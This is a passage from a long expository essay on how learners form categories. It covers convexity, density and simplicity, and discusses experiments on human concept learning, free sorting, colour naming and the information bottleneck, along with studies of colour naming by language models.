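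Convexity lets a learner go beyond its examples. If a convex category includes animals of 1 cm and 8 cm, it must also include an animal of 4.5 cm. Convexity also drastically reduces the number of possible concepts when the items lie on a line. If we could arrange the 24 tennis days in a single order, only 301 of the 16,777,216 sets of days would be unbroken runs (counting the empty set).

In a plane, however, convexity may rule out nothing. If we place the 24 days around a circle and join any selection of them with straight lines, the resulting polygon is convex and contains none of the other days. All 16,777,216 sets then have a convex boundary, so knowing only that the true concept is convex doesn't help a learner narrow them down. The learner needs a further preference, such as one for polygons with few sides.

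The philosopher Corina Strößner has linked convexity to peaks of density. For example, the region where a single bell curve is above any given threshold is convex. It is an interval in one dimension, an ellipse in two, and the equivalent in more. On a line, each of Hartigan's clusters is an interval and so is convex. But in two or more dimensions, a cluster can be a crescent or a ring, which is in one piece but not convex.

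Ordinary measurements can produce a curved cluster. Suppose the animals all have the same shape, and their weight in grams is the cube of their length in centimetres. Animals of 2 cm and 20 cm then weigh 8 g and 8,000 g. The point halfway between them represents an 11 cm animal that weighs 4,004 g, three times what a real animal of that length would weigh. A convex category that contains both real animals must include this impossible one. If we plot the logarithms of length and weight instead, the animals lie on a straight line, and any point between two of them represents a possible animal.

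The choice of space matters just as much for the number game. People learned "powers of two" from four examples, even though the category is not convex on the ordinary number line. We could make it convex by adding a suitable dimension, but we could also do that for many gerrymandered categories. Gärdenfors himself raised the worry that people could choose a space in which their favourite properties count as natural. For example, if a grue–bleen dimension replaces hue, grue is convex and green is not.

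He answers that people don't choose their spaces freely, because evolution and experience have adapted them to deal successfully with the world. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that this ties concepts to human needs without showing that they match real divisions in the world. In their view, convexity measures "cognitive sparseness", or how economical a concept is for a mind, and can't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. They propose that natural concepts are those people discover by interacting with the real world.

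Scholz and Vosgerau's objection is strong against convexity as a complete account of what makes a category natural. A region for white horses with a single horn could be exactly as convex as one for white horses without. A learner that also uses density can distinguish the two, since observers have reported many horses and no unicorns. This would not satisfy Scholz and Vosgerau, who want natural concepts to be objective, because density still depends on the features and scales somebody chose. For a learner whose main goal is prediction, convexity is more useful for filling in the space between known members than for testing whether a category is real.

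The rule also follows from a prototype model. If the learner assigns every new thing to the nearest typical member, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the categories are all convex. Their boundaries depend on which typical members the learner uses.

### An animal of 13 centimetres

The nine animals leave a gap between 8 and 20 cm. If somebody catches a 13 cm animal, several sensible rules would put it in different categories.

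| Rule | Where the 13 cm animal goes |
|---|---|
| Join the nearest animal in centimetres | With the 8 cm animal |
| Join the nearest animal by ratio | With the 20 cm animal |
| Join the nearest average, with two groups | With the long animals |
| Join the nearest average, with three groups | With {6,7,8} |
| Fit a bell curve to each of two groups, each with its own width | With the short animals |

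The last rule gives the strongest odds, more than 10¹⁸ to 1 for the short group, because the six short animals vary much more than the three long ones. These odds come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the fitted curves in a region where nobody has caught anything. Under the size principle, a tight interval around either group would exclude the new animal. All the rules in the table classify the nine animals already caught the same way and put the boundary for the long animals somewhere in the gap.

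Density limits how much the choice of boundary matters. If 9,000 randomly caught animals include none from a region we chose in advance, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one animal in 3,000 falls there. A learner that misclassifies the whole region will therefore rarely be wrong. This is a good practical reason to run boundaries through sparse regions, whether or not the boundaries are simple.

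The limit applies only while new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the trapper moves to an island where most animals are about 13 cm long, the choice among the five rules affects most of the catch, and the old density doesn't help with that choice. Goodman's emeralds are an extreme case, because "green" and "grue" differ only for emeralds that nobody can have examined yet.

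## Checking both rules against how people sort and learn

Psychologists have studied how people learn categories that an experimenter has labelled and how they sort unlabelled things into their own groups. The easiest results to interpret come from sets of things with no clusters, where density gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

The classic puzzles that Sanborn and colleagues gave REFRESH use eight objects, one for each combination of three features, such as small or large, square or round, and white or black. The objects are the corners of a cube in the feature space. If a learner sees each object equally often, every corner has the same probability, so there are no clusters. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects for a category. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins sorted these 70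 categories into six types, ignoring which feature has which role.

| Type | Members of the category | Conditions in Feldman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | All the small objects | 1 |
| II | Small squares and large circles | 4 |
| III | Small objects except the black circle, plus the large black square | 6 |
| IV | Small objects except the black circle, plus the large white square | 6 |
| V | Small objects except the black circle, plus the large black circle | 6 |
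| VI | Small white square, small black circle, large black square, large white circle | 10 |

Adults learned type I most easily, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. Type VI was the hardest. In that type, changing any one feature of any object moves it to the other category.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained this order by description length. He measured a category's Boolean complexity, the number of conditions in the shortest logical formula for it. Type II, for example, is "small and square, or large and round", which has four conditions. Listing any category's members takes 12, because each of the four objects has three features.

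Feldman also tested a much wider range of categories, 41 types with three or four features. People looked at drawings of imaginary amoebas for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of a category in the top half of the screen and the other amoebas below. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which were members. They did better when the category had a shorter formula, and also when it had fewer members than non-members. Together these two effects explained about half the variation in performance.

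The effect of size may explain the older finding that people learn "blue and round" more easily than "blue or round". Both rules have two conditions, but "and" picks out one of the four combinations of colour and shape, while "or" picks out three.

The match with the six types depends on the approximate method Feldman used to shorten the formulas. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) gives shorter formulas for some of the types, and with these, Boolean complexity no longer predicts the right order of difficulty. For instance, type III can be written as "small and white, or square and black", which has four conditions, the same number as type II, although people find type II easier.

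The lengths also depend on the description language. Type VI contains the objects with an even number of the features "large", "round" and "black". Type VI would have a short description in a language with a term for "an even number of". People find type VI very hard, so their language for categories probably has no such term. We can therefore use the experiments to learn something about which descriptions are short for people, but not to show that people prefer whatever is simplest in every language.

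Other explanations of the order of difficulty use different measures of simplicity. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) proposed that a category is easier to learn if more of its members stay in it when one of their features changes. In type I, we can change the shape or colour of any member without removing it from the category. In type II, we can change only the colour, and in type VI, any change removes the member.

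Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) developed a model called Rational Rules, which gives shorter rules a higher prior probability and allows some examples to break the rule. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports the model's error rates for types I to VI as 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which puts the types in an order very close to the human one. The order depends slightly on how reliable the model assumes its examples to be. At the lowest reliability setting, type II becomes harder than type III.

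Categories with continuous features show a similar trend. Fass and Feldman, in *Categorization Under Complexity*, had 14 people play a video game in which they shot enemy spaceships and let friendly ones land. The ships varied in two measurements. They divided the feature space into a grid of 16 squares, and in each of 12 games a different set of four squares formed one of the two categories. Ships were equally likely to come from anywhere in the grid, so the overall density was again flat.

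Fass and Feldman described each category as a set of rectangles. A single block of four squares took about 6.5 bits to describe, and the most scattered category took about 27. People did worse on categories with longer descriptions, and description length explained about 38% of the variation in scores. A diagonal line of squares took 25 bits, but only because the description language had upright rectangles and no diagonal strips.

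This experiment doesn't separate simplicity from density very well. The overall density was flat, but each category had its own density. A learner who remembers friendly ships and assumes similar ships are friendly will also do better when all the friendly ships are in one block.

### A density for each category

The same idea applies to the eight objects. Once a learner has labels, it can estimate a separate density for each category and assign each object to the category under which that object is more probable. Prototype and exemplar models do this in different ways, and their results differ on the six types.

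Type IV suits a learner with one prototype per category, because every member has at least two of the features "small", "square" and "white". But in types II and VI, the average of each category is the centre of the cube, so such a learner can't tell the two categories apart. People do learn type II, so they must be storing more than one average for each category.

The best-known exemplar model is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model. In its simplest form, it adds up an object's similarities to the stored members of each category. The probability of choosing a category is then that category's share of the total similarity.

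Suppose that each feature on which two objects differ multiplies their similarity by s, a number between 0 and 1. In type II, the small white square has a similarity of 1 to itself, s to the small black square, s² to the large white circle and s³ to the large black circle. Its total similarity to all eight objects is (1 + s)³, so the probability of a correct answer is

(1 + s + s² + s³) / (1 + s)³.

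The similarities act like the humps in a kernel density estimate, and s acts like the bandwidth. If s is 0.5, the average probabilities of a correct answer are as follows.

| Type | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| I | 0.67 |
| IV | 0.63 |
| III | 0.61 |
| V | 0.57 |
| II | 0.56 |
| VI | 0.52 |

The order is the same for every value of s between 0 and 1. It differs from the order for adults in the original experiments, mainly in that type II is fifth instead of second. But Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (*Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, 2014) point out that many other learners follow this order. Adults follow it exactly when the features are integral, like hue and saturation. Four rhesus monkeys found type II harder than the average of types III, IV and V. Children aged 3, 5 and 8, who tried only types I to IV, found type II the hardest.

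A density estimate for each category predicts the order of difficulty for learners who compare whole objects, while short rules predict it for adults who can consider one feature at a time. Pape and colleagues capture both orders with a single measure. They calculate how uncertain a learner still is about an object's category after finding out some of its features. If the learner can choose the most informative features, the measure gives the order for adults with separable features. Averaging over all choices of features gives the order for learners who compare whole objects.

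Exemplar models can also get closer to the usual adult order by giving some features more attention than others. If a learner of type II ignores colour and splits all attention equally between size and shape, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.56 to 0.61. With the best division of attention for each type, types III, IV and V reach 0.60 to 0.63. Type II is then about as hard as these three, instead of clearly harder.

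That may be more accurate than the 1961 order. Pape and colleagues cite a review and new experiments in which adults found type II no easier than types III to V unless the instructions encouraged them to look for rules or attend to particular features. Some people learned type II very quickly and others slowly, so the average depends on how many of each take part. Boolean complexity alone doesn't explain why instructions matter so much.

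### Rules before exceptions

Type V is useful for observing a preference for simple rules, because size alone gives the right category for six of the eight objects. The exceptions are the small black circle and the large black circle. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people learn a Type V category using pictures of bugs, over five blocks of 48 trials with feedback after each answer.

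When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed in the same proportions throughout, 48% of people were following the one-feature rule by the third block, and 25% had learned both the rule and the exceptions. In the first block, people were right about the exceptions only 44% of the time. This is worse than guessing, as we would expect if many were applying the rule to every bug.

Rubruck and colleagues also trained a separate small neural network on the sequence of bugs each person saw. The networks also learned the rule first and initially did worse than chance on the exceptions, though nobody had programmed them to look for short rules. The researchers attribute this to starting training with very small connection strengths, which leads the networks to first learn the patterns that explain most of the data.

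A density estimate with a wide bandwidth could produce the same early errors. In the exemplar calculation, if s is 0.5, a learner has a 48% chance of being right about each exception and at least a 59% chance of being right about every other object. The chance for each exception is below 50% whenever s is greater than about 0.41. Narrowing the bandwidth corrects the errors. People's early mistakes are therefore weak evidence that they are using a rule.

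People's reaction times are better evidence. In the first two blocks, they took about as long over exceptions as over other bugs, which suggests that they weren't yet using the features that set the exceptions apart. From the third block on, they took about 8% to 11% longer over exceptions.

The order of the examples made a large difference. Some people started with only rule-following bugs and saw more exceptions in each successive block. At the end, 65% of them had learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw the usual mixture and 19% of those who saw fewer exceptions in each successive block. The three orders ranked the same way for the networks.

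In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned a different category, using either one feature or a combination of two. They then learned the rule with exceptions. When the exceptions were not introduced gradually, 42% of those who had started with one feature learned the full category by the last block, compared with 51% of those who had started with two. When the exceptions were introduced gradually, the figures were 79% and 73%. The preference for one-feature rules therefore comes at least partly from experience, and the right sequence of examples can overcome it.

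### Sorting without labels

In all these experiments, someone had already chosen the categories. In a free-sorting experiment, people instead divide a set of unfamiliar things into as many groups as they like.

Pothos and Chater ran four experiments of this kind to test their simplicity model, which favours the grouping that saves the most bits in describing which pairs of things are more alike. In the first, ten people drew loops around dots on paper. In the second, 28 people sorted drawings of stars that varied in inner and outer diameter. In the third, another 28 sorted the same stars while imagining they were packing them into boxes. The table shows how many people produced the grouping with the shortest description.

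| Set of ten things | Dots (10 people) | Stars (28 people) | Stars for packing (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| One big and one small cluster | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Three clusters | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Little structure | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten things can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so this is a lot of agreement. Because most of those groupings would look absurd to anyone, Pothos and Chater compared each count with the average for the groupings that people produced. For the two clusters of stars, 28 people produced 18 different groupings, an average of about 1.6 people per grouping, and eight people chose the predicted one.

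The prediction failed for the three clusters of stars. The most popular grouping merged two of the three, so people cut the cluster tree at a higher level than the model did. When people sorted the stars for packing, 17 chose the three groups. The packing instructions were to put stars of similar size in each box and to use few kinds of box, so the purpose of sorting may have affected the number of groups.

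In the fourth experiment, 29 people sorted 11 squares filled with circles. They then rated how similar the squares were, and Pothos and Chater used these ratings instead of physical measurements. Eleven of the 29 people chose the predicted three groups.

Pothos and Chater accept that these results don't favour their model over models that estimate densities. Every cluster was roughly bell-shaped, so a density model could have found the same groups. The instructions may also have added a preference for simplicity, since people in the second experiment were asked not to use more groups than necessary.

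### Tight groups and distant groups

In a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring category intuitiveness in unconstrained categorization tasks*, Pothos, Perlman and colleagues (2011) gave 169 students nine sets of 16 spider-like drawings. The drawings varied in body and leg length, and the sets had different kinds of clusters. The researchers measured how obvious each set's most popular grouping was by counting how many people produced it.

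| Set | People choosing the most popular grouping | Greatest distance within a group | Average distance between group centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clusters | 60 | 1.41 | 8.05 |
| Three clusters | 55 | 2.24 | 8.48 |
| Two clusters of unequal size | 33 | 3.61 | 10.30 |
| Two clusters | 32 | 2.83 | 10.25 |
| Two poorly separated clusters | 17 | 3.61 | 4.61 |
| Two spread-out clusters | 8 | 4.24 | 8.66 |
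| Two clusters with ambiguous points | 3 | 4.24 | 6.10 |
| Random points | 3 | 4.47 | 5.97 |
| A small cluster among scattered points | 2 | 4.74 | 6.30 |

Altogether, people produced more than 1,100 different groupings. Sixteen things can be grouped in about 10.5 billion ways, yet 60 people independently produced the same five groups. Only eight people agreed on the two spread-out groups, even though a wide gap separated those groups.

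Pothos and colleagues estimated how much each feature of the sets contributed to agreement. On a common scale, the weights were –0.98 for the spread of the clusters, 0.19 for the separation between them, –0.16 for whether they were equal in size, and 0.02 for their number. Agreement thus seems to depend far more on how tight the clusters are than on how far apart they are.

These exact weights are very uncertain, because they come from only nine sets, and estimating four weights and a baseline leaves four degrees of freedom. Every set also had 16 drawings, so sets with more clusters had fewer drawings in each, and their clusters tended to be tighter. The comparison between two compact clusters and two spread-out ones is more convincing, because the number and sizes of the groups were the same. Agreement fell from 32 people for the compact clusters to 8 for the spread-out ones. The centres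 of the spread-out clusters were also slightly closer together, but people agreed more often about two other clusters whose centres were much closer still.

Pothos and colleagues then tested how well six models predicted the amount of agreement. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Model | How it judges a grouping | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SUSTAIN | Things join the most similar cluster or start a new one | 0.90 |
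| Geometric model | Average distance within groups divided by average distance between them | 0.83 |
| DIVA | A neural network learns to reconstruct the members of each group | 0.80 |
| Unsupervised exemplar model | How well the other things predict each thing's group | 0.71 |
| Anderson's rational model | Probability, with a prior over groupings | 0.43 |
| Simplicity model | Description length of the comparisons | 0.21 |

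SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, sorts items into clusters one at a time. Each new item activates the existing clusters according to how similar it is to them. If no cluster is active enough, the item starts a new one. The model also learns to give some features more weight, with a bias towards using only a few. It can behave like a prototype model, with one cluster per category, or like an exemplar model, with one cluster per item.

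Pothos and colleagues got the correlation of 0.90 by trying 40 values for the threshold at which SUSTAIN starts a new cluster and keeping the best. The geometric model did almost as well with nothing to adjust, so the results give little reason to prefer SUSTAIN's more complicated account.

The simplicity model did worst because its code saves the most bits when there are a few large groups. Sixteen drawings give 7,140 comparisons between pairs of drawings. Two groups of eight determine 3,584 of these, whereas five groups of three or four determine only 1,836. The model therefore rates the five tight clusters as much less obvious than the two spread-out ones, the opposite of what people's agreement suggests. It also uses only which of two distances is greater, so once two groups are completely separate, making them tighter doesn't improve their score.

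This counts against that particular code more than against simplicity in general. A code for the positions of the points, like Mahon and Lapata's, does reward tightness. The experiment also took people's favourite grouping as given and tested whether the models could predict how many people would choose it. A model could fail at this and still pick the favourite grouping in each set.

The results don't clearly favor density either. Anderson's density model had trouble with the five clusters because of its penalty for new groups. At one setting it split one of the clusters into single drawings, and at a very slightly different setting it put all 16 drawings in one group.

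Some density methods give tightness more weight than separation. HDBSCAN's score uses 1/radius, so halving the spacing within a group from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 per member, while doubling the group's distance from its neighbours from 8 to 16 adds only about 0.06. Pothos and colleagues didn't test HDBSCAN, so we don't know how well it would predict the rest of their results.

### Sorting by one feature

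In other experiments, people ignore all but one of the features. In 1972 Stephen Handel and Shiro Imai found that people tended to sort by one feature when the features were easy to separate and by overall similarity when they weren't. Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks found in 1995 that people usually sorted by one feature unless the experimenters encouraged them to compare the items in pairs.

People may sort by one feature because the rule has the shortest description, as in type I, and is easy to apply, since they can look at one object at a time without remembering the others. The task can also encourage this, as when Regehr and Brooks always asked for exactly two groups, which people can make immediately by using a single feature with two values. In a theory by Woo-kyoung Ahn and Douglas Medin, people start from the most noticeable feature and make one group for each of its values.

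People are less likely to sort by a single feature when they can choose the number of groups. In the experiment with spider-like drawings, people had to use both lengths to produce the five groups. However, the instructions described the two lengths as equally important, which would have discouraged sorting by only one. Pothos and colleagues mention an earlier free-sorting experiment without such instructions in which people also showed no general preference for one feature.

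People may sometimes sort by one feature because of how things look to them, rather than because they prefer simple categories. If someone barely notices the spiders' legs, the drawings lie along a single line in that person's feature space, so a density rule would also sort them by body length. Pothos and Chater expected this explanation to hold, but left open the possibility that people have a separate bias towards categories of a certain shape.

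### Theories that hold categories together

Free sorting uses unfamiliar things so that people can't rely on what they already know, as they nearly always can outside the laboratory. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity isn't enough to explain why some categories make sense and others don't. They argued that people's everyday theories about the world hold a category together.

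Young children who learn that a person has a spleen are more willing to believe that a worm has one than that a toy monkey does, although the toy looks much more like a person. They seem to rely on some idea of what living things have inside them.

This is a serious problem for any rule that uses only visible features, but less so for density in general, because people and worms could be close together in a space that includes breathing, growing and eating. Someone still has to choose those features over shape and number of limbs, and on Murphy and Medin's view, the child does so using a theory of living things.

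Pothos and Chater reply that a simplicity principle could include theories as well as similarities. A few general statements about how birds live and reproduce shorten the description of every bird, so they could justify the category in the same way that shared feathers do. The extension is reasonable, but their model doesn't include it, and they acknowledge that general knowledge has been very hard to express in formal models. Some categories also depend on what people do with their members. Corkscrews vary widely in size, colour and mechanism, but people group them because they all open bottles.

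## Allowing for what the categories are used for

Corkscrews form a category because of what people do with them, but density and simplicity, as described so far, don't depend on anyone's purposes. Purposes also help to answer Yudkowsky's passing question of why a learner that knew the full probability density would draw boundaries at all, since it could already predict every hidden property as well as possible.

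### Memory and communication

One reason is limited memory. Five yes-or-no features, like those of the bleggs and rubes, have 32 combinations. A full table of their probabilities needs 31 numbers, since the last one follows from the rest. If the features are independent within each kind, 11 numbers are enough, one for the share of bleggs and ten for the probability of each feature in each kind. With forty features, the full table needs over a trillion numbers and the version with two kinds needs 81.

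But a learner with limited memory could do without categories. It could store how common each of the forty features is and how strongly each pair goes together, which takes 40 + 780 = 820 numbers. Such a learner would know that most furry objects are flexible and most blue ones are egg-shaped without dividing objects into bleggs and rubes. Even a learner that stores two kinds needn't assign each object to one of them. If it is 60% sure that an object is a blegg, and nearly all bleggs but hardly any rubes contain vanadium, it can put the probability that the object contains vanadium at about 60%.

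A capable enough system might therefore predict well without discrete concepts. The extreme case is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, and so does not need a concept of a tree. We can infer little about real systems from AIXI because it requires unlimited computing power, but nobody has shown that every fast method of prediction must use concepts.

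Communication gives a stronger reason for boundaries, because a speaker has to choose one word from a limited vocabulary. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a game in which they had to communicate to tell colours apart. The networks' colour vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy in a very similar way to human languages. This depended on the messages being discrete, like words. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that efficient categories are a general property of discrete communication and don't require human biology.

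### Words for what people want

In the comments on *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, a reader named Ben Jones described a word that is useful even though it doesn't mark a dense region. Suppose he collects vanadium but can only carry rocks below a certain size. He calls a small rock that contains vanadium a "Sparg", so he can say he found five Spargs today. A rock's size has nothing to do with its vanadium content, so the word seems to have the same fault as "wiggin".

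One reply was that "Sparg" predicts what Jones will do. Suppose 30% of rocks are small and, independently, 10% contain vanadium, so that 3% are Spargs. Jones takes home every Sparg he comes across and nothing else, which amounts to 10% of the small rocks and 30% of the rocks with vanadium. If we add "Jones takes it home" as a third feature, all three features occur together in 3% of rocks, compared with only 0.09% if they were unrelated. The combination is therefore unusually dense in Yudkowsky's sense.

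This reply makes the density rule much easier to satisfy. Any word that people act on will pass, because their actions create the correlation. Another commenter imagined someone casting a film who needs a black-haired, green-eyed actor and so has a motive for using the word "wiggin". The commenter denied that this makes wiggins a natural group or tells anyone what else to expect of them. By the logic of the reply, though, the word would predict who gets the part.

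Purposes seem to affect which features a learner includes. Davis gives the example of dolphins, which cluster with fish on some features and with other mammals on others. Which features matter depends on what somebody wants to predict. Once we have chosen the features and their scales, which cluster dolphins belong to is a question of fact.

Davis also warns against drawing a boundary for its effect on other people. Suppose a company promotes a sorter to "Vice President of Sorting" without changing the job. Only the business card is different, but people who hear the title will expect the authority and salary that usually come with it. One way to distinguish the title from Jones's word "sparg" is that the title would lose its effect if every listener knew exactly what it covered, while "sparg" would still be useful.

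### Colour names

It is hard to measure how much each influence contributes to the categories people use for rocks and job titles. Colour names are a better test because researchers can measure how common colours are, how similar they look to people, and how various languages divide them.

The main source of data is the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialized societies named 330 colour chips and picked out the best example of each colour term. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* describes 320 of the chips as a grid of forty evenly spaced hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available. The other ten run from white to black. The survey followed a study of 20 languages by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, who reported in 1969 that languages divide colours in consistent ways. In a language with two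 main colour terms, for example, one typically covers white, red and yellow, and the other black, green and blue.

The density rule suggests that colour categories should follow the colours that people see most. Yendrikhovskij tested this idea in *On colour categorization of nature* (1998), using the colours in 630 natural images. He placed the colours in a space where distance roughly matches how different they look, and grouped them with K-means. In *Computing color categories* (2000), he reported that the predicted location, order and number of categories generally agreed with Berlin and Kay's findings.

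This is weaker support for density than it seems. K-means finds groups in any data, so the agreement doesn't show that natural colours form clusters. The colour space also comes from human perception. Yendrikhovskij proposed that colour categories result from a trade-off between representing colours accurately and keeping the system simple, so he didn't rely on density alone.

In 2007, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal tried to explain colour names without using the frequency of colours. They scored each way of dividing the chips by how well it groups similar colours and separates dissimilar ones, measuring similarity in another perceptual space, CIELAB. Every chip counts equally, so the density is flat, as it was for Shepard's eight objects. Some divisions still score higher than others because the space of visible colours has an irregular shape. For instance, the most vivid yellows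 are light and the most vivid blues are dark. If the colours formed a perfect circle, we could rotate all the boundaries by the same amount without changing the score.

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal found that the best-scoring divisions resembled those of real languages, but they considered only systems of up to six categories. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) applied the same score to eleven categories, the number in most industrialized societies, and got unsatisfactory results. The results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria begin to matter as colour vocabularies become more complex.

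Colour names may depend partly on how often people need to talk about each colour, which can differ from how often they see it. The sky fills much of the view outdoors, but people seldom need to tell one patch of it from another. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* discusses evidence that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured, and concludes that need and perception both affect colour names. On this account, density still matters, but it depends on how often colours come up in conversation.

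### The information bottleneck

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) combines perception, need and simplicity in one model. A speaker uses a word for a colour they have in mind, and a listener infers from the word which colour the speaker probably meant. Because perception is imprecise, the speaker's meaning, M, is a bell curve in CIELAB space centred on the intended chip. Its width is a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. Need is represented by the probability of each meaning coming up.

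Complexity and accuracy are the same measures as in Imel and Zaslavsky's study of convexity. If W is the word and Y the colour, complexity is the mutual information I(M;W) and accuracy is I(W;Y). The best vocabulary is the one that minimizes

I(M;W) − β · I(W;Y).

The number β is how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. If β is 1 or less, a single word for everything is best. As β grows without limit, the best vocabulary approaches one with a separate word for every chip.

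To try this on the nine animals, suppose someone glimpses one of them, each being equally likely, and tells a friend about it. The speaker can barely distinguish the animals within a run of three, but always recognizes the long animals as long. After seeing one of the six short animals, the speaker gives a probability of 3/4 to the right run and 1/4 to the other short run.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
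|---|---|---|
| One word for all nine | 0 | 0 |
| Two words: six short, three long | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Three words, one for each run | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| Nine words | 3.17 | 1.04 |
| Three words: {1,6,20}, {2,7,21}, {3,8,22} | 1.58 | 0 |

Moving from two words to three adds 0.67 bits of complexity but only about 0.13 bits of accuracy. Among these vocabularies, two words are therefore best when β is between 1 and about 5.3, and three are best above that. So β determines where to cut the cluster tree. Nine words are never best, because they require twice the complexity of three without helping the listener.

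The scattered groups in the last row are exactly as complex as the three runs, so complexity here doesn't mean the length of a category's description. The scattered groups do badly because the listener learns nothing from the speaker's words. If the speaker could identify every animal perfectly, accuracy would equal complexity for every vocabulary in the table, and the scattered groups would do as well as the runs. The preference for compact groups therefore comes from the assumption that perception blurs similar things together.

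Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the best possible vocabularies with those in the World Color Survey and American English, fitting one number, β, to each language. Languages left out when estimating how often each colour comes up were on average 0.18 bits from the theoretical limit. A rival model that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms left an average gap of 0.70 bits. The bottleneck model's categories also resembled the real ones more closely. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18 for the bottleneck model and 0.47 for the rival.

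This is a good fit for a model with so few adjustable parameters. Its weakest part is the estimate of need, because Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred how often colours come up from the colour names, averaged over languages. Testing the model on languages they had left out guards against fitting the quirks of one language, but it doesn't show that people talk about those colours as often as the estimate implies.

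The same approach has worked outside colour. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications to personal pronouns, words such as "this" and "that", and grammatical markers such as tense. Imel and Zaslavsky found that the most efficient colour vocabularies are also mostly convex, which helps explain why convexity and efficiency so often occur together.

Colour vocabularies are efficient even though nobody designs them to be. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, used neural networks to simulate how this could happen. When each generation learned its words from the last and also used them to communicate, the networks developed efficient vocabularies similar to human ones. Learning alone and communication alone produced this result less clearly.

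### Whether language models name colours efficiently

Language models learn from human text, but nobody trains them to balance complexity against accuracy. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 chips using fourteen English colour terms. They presented each colour as red, green and blue values, or as an image if the model accepted images.

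Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally had colour categories that were more efficient and closer to those of English, though the instruction-trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, still did poorly. No model matched English exactly, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came close. Many of the others had simpler systems than English. A few divided colours more like speakers of other languages do, such as Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey. In one model whose training Imel and Zaslavsky could follow, most of the improvement came in a late stage that included examples of following instructions.

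A model could do well on this test by repeating what it has read about English colour words. To look for a bias of the model's own, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment that Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths had run with people in 2013. It starts with made-up words assigned to colours at random. The first learner sees some of these pairs and then labels all 330 chips. The next learner sees a sample of those labels and does the same, for up to 13 generations. If the learners are Bayesian and share the same prior, the chain eventually produces each vocabulary with the probability that the prior gives it. The final vocabularies therefore reveal the learners' inductive bias. In the experiment with people, the random vocabularies gradually came to resemble those of real languages.

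Imel and Zaslavsky used four of the models that had done well in the first test, without telling them that the numbers stood for colours. All four made the random vocabularies more efficient, coming close to the theoretical limit after about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the same range of complexity as human languages. The other three ended up with simple vocabularies, perhaps because they had trouble using dozens of examples at once (the version with fourteen words required 84).

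Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and aren't merely copying patterns from their training data. The models couldn't have copied the made-up words, but they may have recognized the numbers as colours. In the naming test, the best models did much worse with CIELAB coordinates, although these match human perception better. Gemini also had trouble grouping circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them when it received the measurements as numbers. It formed increasingly compact groups only when it saw pictures. Both results suggest that the bias depends partly on how familiar the input is. Imel and Zaslavsky say that its origin is unclear. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

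A model may name things efficiently and still differ greatly from people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models' colour terms lie near the same theoretical limit as human ones. According to the paper, the models' embeddings also reproduce the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models that learn by matching images with captions, comparing the colours each model linked to 100 words with the colours people associate with them. People disagree among themselves, but in every family of models a substantial share of the results was well outside the human range. The choice of training data made a large difference. The test measures agreement with people, which efficiency doesn't guarantee. A language with three colour terms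 and a language with eleven can both be close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, yet a speaker of one who borrowed the other's words would often misunderstand them. An AI that has to learn what people mean by words for their values could misunderstand those words in the same way.

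## Finding out which bias a neural network applies

Imel and Zaslavsky detected a bias in how language models name colours but couldn't tell where it came from. Biases are easier to trace in smaller networks, because researchers can keep the data the same and change one part of the learner at a time.

The most direct test uses contrastive learning, in which a network forms groups without labels. A program makes altered copies of each image by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. It then trains the network to give copies of the same image similar embeddings and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Researchers then test the embeddings with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a classifier this simple can separate cats from dogs, the network had already learned to give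 them largely distinct embeddings without labels.

### Contrastive learning as clustering

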